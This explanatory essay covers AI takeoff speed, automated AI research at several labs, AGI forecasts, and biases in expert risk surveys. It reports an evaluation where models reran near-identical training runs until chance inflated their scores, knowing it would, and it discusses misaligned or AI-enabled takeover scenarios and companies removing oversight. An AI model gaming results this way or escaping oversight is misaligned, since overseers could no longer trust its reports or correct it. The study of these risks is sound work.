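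A broader explosion might succeed even if a software explosion failed. Better AI can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. AI can also earn money that pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in what they call an innovation network, where progress in each sector makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

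A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this changes the result. If λ is 0.8, β is 1, and research effort rises only in step with software quality, then λ − β is −0.2 and growth slows down. If better software also brings in money for extra chips, so that effort rises with A^1.5, the effect of λ becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the difference becomes +0.2. Growth then speeds up, even though ideas are just as hard to find as before.

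In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The simulation shows that a little automation in other sectors can matter. But it assumes the full automation of software research, which is one of the main things people disagree about. Real growth would also reach some physical limit before becoming infinite.

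### Two camps at CSET's workshop

CSET's workshop in July 2025 brought together researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability. The other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

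- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of research and raises productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon removes those obstacles.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more research, but the extra research does not yield enough new capability to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot, for example, come up with whole new research programmes. People remain closely involved and set the pace.
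- If the "pie" of research keeps expanding, progress can be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The first two scenarios correspond to λ above or below β. In the other two, people stay involved because research effort rises less than proportionally with AI.

Both groups could explain away evidence against them. In 2025, AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress might attribute this to limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress might blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once those were fixed. As AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress might see the start of an intelligence explosion. Those who expected slow progress might answer that AI was automating only work that is easy to describe and check, and that progress would stall again once that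 work ran out.

Despite this, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start to prepare, but they disagreed about how likely it is. Earlier interviews had shown a similar division. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) saw particular promise in coding and debugging, but the researchers disagreed substantially about when AI would do all their work.

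### How much research did AI do in 2026?

OpenAI announced in its September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This ratio measures running time, not useful results, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

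The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a follow-up in November, gave better evidence of results. It reports that in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed.

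EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Under Amdahl's law, the weakest areas could limit the whole company's progress even if the average success rate kept rising.

AI may be starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment.

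#### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct estimate of AI's effect on the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would like.

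Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a broad index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

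The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The figures also cover well-specified tasks, so they do not show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's own measurements help show how such a speed-up could happen. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. The speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps people with the tasks they lead. But the 26% figure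 is uncertain because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Takeoff speed depends largely on whether the speed-up will grow. A company that doubles its pace once and stays there has gained a lot, but it is not in an intelligence explosion. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to expect more acceleration in the short term, though a bottleneck may become obvious only when a company reaches it.

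Progress can also speed up for other reasons. The best score on the Epoch AI capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI agents were doing far less research then than they do now, so the speedup probably came mostly from a new method that people found.

#### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

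By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

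However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he meant AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true, although they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress will slow unless research effort keeps growing. AI might supply much of the extra effort and still only keep the pace steady, as in the middle row of the table. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than the October report covered. Either way, the report is evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without an immediate intelligence explosion.

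#### Can AI invent a training method?

Coding is only part of research, so Epoch AI tested the whole process. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. For comparison, they used a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

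Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. People therefore had to check everything, which is the kind of remaining human task that limits a speed-up.

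Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, not just coming up with them. They also say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. They found that the agents could do all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls benchmarks of automated research helpful but notes that they cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

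AI's achievements in mathematics make it hard to claim that AI lacks original ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that a specialist said the proof contained a completely new construction. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, whereas a new training method may need weeks of costly experiments to show whether it works. This difference supports the view that experiments will be the main bottleneck more than the view that AI will always need people for the creative part.

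Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI is already good enough at coding to automate a major part of AI research. He accepts that there is little evidence so far that AI has the rare insights that change a whole field. But he said in a later discussion that companies would become faster and more efficient even if AI improved only at engineering.

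#### Software or computing power?

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible only if software is an important source of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Automated researchers could therefore make a great deal of progress without ever-larger training runs.

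But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true, because a company can spend a great deal on experiments to learn how to train its final model fairly cheaply. In the equation, better algorithms raise A, while the computing power used to find them is part of R. Kaplan's evidence therefore supports the expectation of large gains from software, but it does not show that AI researchers could keep making those gains with a fixed number of chips.

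Past trends cannot easily settle this, because AI companies have increased their research staff and computing power at the same time. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. For example, a company could give equally skilled teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discovered. If the teams with the least computing power did almost as well as the others, a software explosion would look much more plausible.

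## How fast do researchers expect takeoff to be, and does that change which risk they fear?

AI researchers generally doubt that AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them within two years, while some AI safety experts think it could take months or even weeks. A fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes and could give one company or country a decisive lead, so it gives more reason to fear misaligned AI or a human takeover. But a slow takeoff could also lead to either, and there is only weak evidence that researchers who expect different speeds fear different risks. Most surveys measure when respondents expect AGI to arrive, and it is hard to infer from that how fast they expect AI to improve afterwards.

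### What researchers at large and safety experts expect

AI Impacts asked about takeoff in its October 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues had respondents imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asked how likely two further developments were. The median answers were:

| Development | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
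| AI becomes vastly better than people in every profession | 10% | 60% |

The second row is closest to what this debate means by takeoff. The median respondent thought a takeoff of under two years unlikely and one of under thirty years more likely than not. Opinions were much the same in 2016, long before ChatGPT, when three of the four medians were identical and the other was 50%.

A third question asked about the intelligence explosion argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question allowed five years instead of the two in the table, so this answer is less bold than it sounds next to the table's figures.

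The two years also begin late, once machines do every task better than people, including surgery and plumbing. By then, machines would probably have been far better than people at some tasks for years. A respondent could therefore expect AI to transform research very quickly and still give a low answer, because most of the change would come before the two years began.

AI safety experts seem to expect a faster takeoff, although few have given an answer. Of 17 interviewed in 2023 and 2024, four considered a "hard takeoff" (one lasting months, days or even hours) likely and one considered it unlikely. The other 12 did not discuss the question or gave no clear answer. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having out-of-control superhuman AI systems in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months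 and a couple of years. A government might pass and enforce a new law in two years, but it is very unlikely to do so in a month.

Krueger thought takeoff could be fast even without AI improving itself, because tension between countries might lead them to abandon safeguards, or AI systems might quickly gain access to more computing power or to robots.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

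Krueger later helped run a larger set of interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on conversations with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The team invited 182 people, finding many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations. Those who agreed to take part had probably thought more about an intelligence explosion than most AI researchers have.

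Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. They disagreed about whether existing methods would get that far. Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, reports in a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), that 12 of the 21 interviewees who took a clear position expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. Others thought this would take a breakthrough, for instance in memory or creativity.

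During their interviews, 16 of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. But only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, so most of the doubters thought a feedback loop was possible but that something might slow it down. One company researcher objected to the idea of a single day when somebody gets self-improvement working, and thought the process was already under way and much more gradual.

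Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, with exceptions on both sides. One professor, for example, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and once there they watch models exceed expectations. Companies also need to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

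None of this shows which group is right. Company researchers see unreleased models, which should help them predict the next year or two. That access helps much less in predicting whether progress would keep accelerating once people were no longer involved, because nobody has observed that yet.

The study also provides limited evidence about speed, because the definition of an intelligence explosion that Field and colleagues gave their interviewees didn't specify how many months or years it would take. Two people who both expected one could have had very different takeoff speeds in mind. The counts are approximate, since one author identified the themes alone and the AI model Claude sorted some of the answers into categories.

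### A forecast with dates

The *Takeoff Forecast* that accompanies the scenario *AI 2027* puts dates on takeoff. It estimates how many years human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, and how much AI would speed up that work.

The first step is from AI that can replace the best human researchers to AI that is vastly better than them at AI research. In the forecast, this would take 19 years at human pace, or about nine months if AI made the work 25 times faster throughout. But 25 times is only the assumed starting speed, and the pace keeps rising, so the median dates for the two stages are only four months apart. The second step, to superintelligence, would take another 95 years at human pace, but AI would by then work at least 250 times faster and finish in about five months. Takeoff in this forecast therefore runs from July 2027 to April 2028.

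The nine-month estimate is the middle of a range that includes nearly every view in this debate. The 80% interval for the first step is 2.3 to 380 years of human-paced work, and for the second it is 2.4 to a million years. Superintelligence could arrive as early as June 2027 or later than 2100.

Two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places within 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

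### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI are much more common than forecasts of takeoff, and they differ by decades.

| Group | Date of forecast | Level of AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at large (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Leaders in existential risk work (Summit) | February 2026 | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, manual jobs included | 2033 |
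| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that a system on sale beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much |

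The definitions explain part of the spread. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, set a threshold that concerns only AI research, so AI could meet it while still being unable to run a hospital. But definitions do not explain why LEAP's date is 17 years later than the Summit's. LEAP left out physical work, which should make its version of AGI easier to reach. One Summit respondent's dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. LEAP's panel might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived, and the limit on cost could add some delay, but much of the gap still looks like real disagreement.

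LEAP's 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it would pass 50% only in the later 2050s. Experts also gave an 11% chance that AI's effect on the world by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, as one would expect if they think superintelligence by then is possible but unlikely.

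LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate short-term progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that 33% was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. People can also underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about how long the last steps to AGI will take. But if experts keep underestimating progress, their forecast dates may well be too late.

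The AI Futures Project's forecast dates move a great deal. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029, and everyone else on the team thought this less likely. By November, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

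The dates changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, so they were right to change their minds. But METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, so a better measurement could move the dates again.

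The same update implies a forecast of takeoff. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives during 2027, they think AI that can do all white-collar work could well follow in less than a year.

### Why a fast takeoff might favour takeover

People need time to correct mistakes, however fast AI improves. Suppose a company discovers in March that its new model deceives its testers. If the next few models are only slightly more capable, the company has years to find the cause, and other companies can learn from it. If AI is beyond human control by May, the discovery may come too late to help. Speed matters less for dangers that people already understand and have prepared for, but misaligned AI is not yet one of them.

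A faster takeoff also makes a lead more valuable. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI software doubles in quality every year, the company's software is about 19% better than its rival's. If quality doubles every month, the company's software is eight times as good. An advantage that large might be enough to overwhelm everyone else's defences. The result could be AI-enabled human takeover if the AI obeyed the company's leaders, or misaligned takeover if it did not.

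The leader's advantage would be smaller if rivals could use AI to copy or steal its methods. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Theft would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also mean that more groups had a dangerous system.

Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 20 took a position on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. One argued that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling access would be a waste. Others said that companies have to show investors growing revenue and so can't hold a product back. If companies do keep these models internal, rivals and governments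 might not learn of a takeoff until it was nearly over.

A slow takeoff leaves more time for dangers that arise through competition and institutions to develop. Replacing people throughout companies and governments takes years even when the technology is ready, so after a nine-month takeoff, most people would still have their jobs and most soldiers would still be human.

Someone who expects a slow takeoff might therefore put competition first without thinking it any more dangerous than other people do. These invented probabilities show how:

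| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 10% | 2% |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 5% | 2% |
| Competition and gradual loss of control | 3% | 3% |

Competition has the same probability in both columns, but it is the smallest danger in the first and the largest in the second. The total falls from 18% in the first column to 7% in the second, which fits the LEAP experts' view that rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

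### Slow takeovers and fast races

The speed researchers expect is only weakly linked to the risk they fear, because each source of risk can lead to catastrophe whether takeoff is fast or slow. Christiano's second scenario, for example, ends in a misaligned takeover without any sudden leap in ability. A would-be dictator could also replace soldiers and officials with AI over a decade. A slow takeoff helps only if people notice such dangers. Systems that could plan far ahead might avoid the small accidents that would otherwise serve as warnings.

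The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described the opposite case, a fast takeoff that no single system wins. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months, which is slow enough for the advance to spread among them. Each runs a large part of an industry, such as construction or electricity, and tries to maximise production. For the first year this seems wonderful, and many people get free housing and food. By the second year people depend on the systems completely, and any country that tries to slow down falls behind. The systems divide up the planet to avoid fighting one another. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which they don't need themselves.

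The goals in this story are misaligned, since nobody wanted production with those consequences. But competition prevents any country from stopping, even though the takeoff takes only months.

The expectation of a fast takeoff could also make competition more dangerous. If two governments believe that whoever reaches takeoff first will stay ahead for good, each has more reason to rush and to fear that the other will cheat. They might then cut back on safety, even if takeoff later turned out to be slow.

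### Is there a link in the survey data?

Responses from the 2026 Summit are the closest thing to a test of whether expected speed changes which risk researchers fear. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. This is what we would expect if people who foresee rapid change worry more about misalignment.

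However, the organisers asked about timelines, not takeoff speed, and a researcher can expect a short timeline but a slow takeoff, or the reverse, as Byrnes's views show. A short timeline is also a reason to work on alignment regardless of takeoff speed, because it leaves researchers less time to prepare.

Timelines also poorly predicted how worried the Summit respondents were overall. Those who expected AGI later tended to give lower estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship. Because the risk question covered every cause of catastrophe, the correlation doesn't show which causes people feared.

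The older 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers addresses the question more directly because its scenarios differed in speed. Most respondents had lowered their probability for the sudden "Superintelligence" scenario over their careers, but on average they still gave misaligned AI about half of the total probability. As a group, they evidently had not come to rank another risk first after losing confidence in the sudden scenario.

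The 25 interviews suggest that, for many researchers, the expected speed of takeoff does not determine which risk they fear. Eighteen interviewees said that automated AI research would amplify the other dangers, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Field and colleagues' abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six transcripts. One of those six interviewees feared that whoever first automated AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future. The AI Futures Project also expects a fast takeoff, but it mainly fears that companies will let misaligned systems build their own successors.

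Field found that people who expected AI to improve itself past human ability disagreed about whether the result would be good or bad. Optimists argued that people could still set the goals and would benefit from faster science and better medicine. Pessimists replied that once research went better without human oversight, companies would have a strong incentive to remove that oversight.

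## How far do the respondents and the questions shape the answers?

Who answers these surveys and how the questions are worded both strongly affect the results. Selection matters most among AI safety researchers, many of whom took up the work because they were already worried. It explains less of AI Impacts' results, since respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction as the rest. Wording can matter even more than selection. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute changed the scale and added examples of rare events.

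### Who works on AI safety, and who gets invited

People who think an AI catastrophe is likely have a strong reason to work on preventing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 10,000 AI researchers think a catastrophe is likely. If one in ten of them moves into safety work, and one in 200 of the others does, the safety field gains 50 people who are worried and about 48 who are not. Roughly half of safety researchers would then think a catastrophe is likely, compared with 5% of AI researchers overall, even if nobody had learned anything from the work.

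Researchers who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased hiring software, often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a meeting on existential risk. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 also has less reason to start preparing now. Safety researchers could still be right, but their agreement about risks and timelines is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagree are less likely to join them.

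Invitations can narrow the group further. When the organisers of the 2026 Summit published their survey, one critic guessed that the invitees represented only about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, sent them memos by prominent holders of those ideas, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then got the highest score in the survey.

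One of the organisers agreed that the group was selected, since the event was about existential risk, and that the memos and the agenda had probably influenced some people. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the memos they had first highlighted ranked poorly. The organiser also thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos affected the results. Memos about human takeover could have raised the score for that risk, but they are less likely to explain the group's high estimates of overall risk, which probably reflect who was invited more than what they read.

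A second critic said the Summit's main circle does not represent five schools of thought well, including those of MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. One attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The critic was more concerned that an average over everyone at a large meeting gives a few influential thinkers the same weight as everyone else, so it may not describe the views of the field's leaders at all.

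### Who declines to answer

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published at certain venues, but researchers can decline. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did so after reading the questions in the 2023 survey. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them seemed to come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to beat people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

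Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, also did not take part. She told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. Katja Grace told critics of the survey's focus that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

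Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, which counts against part of Mitchell's criticism. Her point about ethics conferences is still valid, because researchers who study AI's social effects might well have ranked the risks differently.

AI Impacts has made several other checks for bias in who took part. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered one reached the end, which means few people did what Dietterich did. In earlier tests, invitations with the logos of different organisations, including MIRI, got similar response rates.

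Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. This is the most convincing evidence that the 5% did not result from worried researchers replying in large numbers. But it also makes the figure less informative, because people can arrive at 5% without having considered the subject.

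Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84%. Those with first degrees from Asia tended to give higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, so the overall estimates might have been slightly higher if all groups had responded at the same rate.

None of these checks measures the views of the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond. Among those who answered, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if no non-respondents agree, to about 94%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but only answers from people who first declined could narrow the range much. AI Impacts suggests paying some people far more than the usual $50 and checking whether their answers differ. In 2024 it asked people who declined for their reasons,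 but only 12 gave any. Two of them included the likely effects of such research among their reasons.

### How low is a low response rate?

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL invited 99,516 researchers to their 2024 survey. Of these, 7.6% started it, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. The team reports 7.6% as its response rate. AI Impacts compares a 4% rate for UCL with its own 15%, but the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and about 14% reached the end of its survey. Measured the same way, AI Impacts got roughly twice UCL's share of invited researchers to start and two and a half times its share to finish.

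The UCL team did not pay its respondents and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts also criticises the team for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys and for not reporting efforts to measure bias. The UCL team mainly criticises AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities, which it argues treats them as forecasters, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

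A low response rate does not by itself discredit a survey. Pew Research Center (2023) reported that 92% of the people it sampled for one opinion poll responded. But they belonged to a standing panel, and counting everyone who had refused to join or had dropped out brought the rate down to 3%. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) explains that panels often report only the response rate for the last stage. If 10% of the people invited join a panel, half of them stay and 60% of those answer a given survey, the panel can report 60% although only 3% of the people invited took part.

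Pew can correct for some of the imbalance by weighting answers, because it knows how many Americans belong to each demographic group. Nobody has a comparable census of AI researchers. LEAP's monthly surveys use a standing panel, so the share of panellists who answer in a given month does not account for the experts who declined to join.

### Naming a worry and estimating a risk

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the greatest worry. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or something similar. The first figure is a share of answers and the second is an estimate of likelihood, so they can't be compared directly. If every researcher thought extinction was 5% likely but worried more about something else, the first figure would be 0% and the second would be 5%.

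The combination is still a little odd, because one might expect someone who saw a 5% chance of everyone dying to worry about that most. Perhaps people worry more about harms they can already see, or perhaps many respondents wrote 5% to mean "unlikely" and would not defend the number. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team used separate codes for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to 12%, more than malicious use, the largest single code. The share of answers with at least one of these codes is probably lower, because an answer could have up to three codes and be counted more than once. The shares for all the codes add up to about 137%. Some of the answers were also not clearly about catastrophe, such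 as one under "advanced AI" that called AGI "the most interesting one".

UCL's main finding still holds after pooling, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. But the 3% figure understates how many researchers worry most about advanced AI itself.

When the same respondents chose AI's negative effects from a list, cybercrime and the use of people's data without consent were among their top three. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. People readily agree that a listed harm is real even if they would not have brought it up. The UCL team had taken its list from a survey of the British public, so the list included harms that pollsters expected the public to fear.

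### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways in 2023. Everyone received the first question in this table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
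| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause that outcome? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause that outcome within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The third question therefore covers less than the second, but its median answer was higher. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. This could also help explain why Bensinger's 2021 survey produced a higher estimate than Clarke's broader question in 2020.

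The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median was 5% on the question where 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 10% on the question where 51% did. A gap of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. However, the same two questions also had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so the difference is probably real but small.

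The table is also relevant to two complaints about the survey. Only the first question required respondents to assume that machines will surpass people at every task, and its median was no higher than the others. The assumption that Dietterich disliked therefore did not produce the 5%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. But the question that came closest to specifying one produced the highest estimates, so adding mechanisms might have raised the estimates further.

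Similarly worded questions can also get different answers. Grace and colleagues cite another team's 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences, which found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

### Tasks or occupations?

In the AI Impacts survey, question wording had its largest effect on forecast dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

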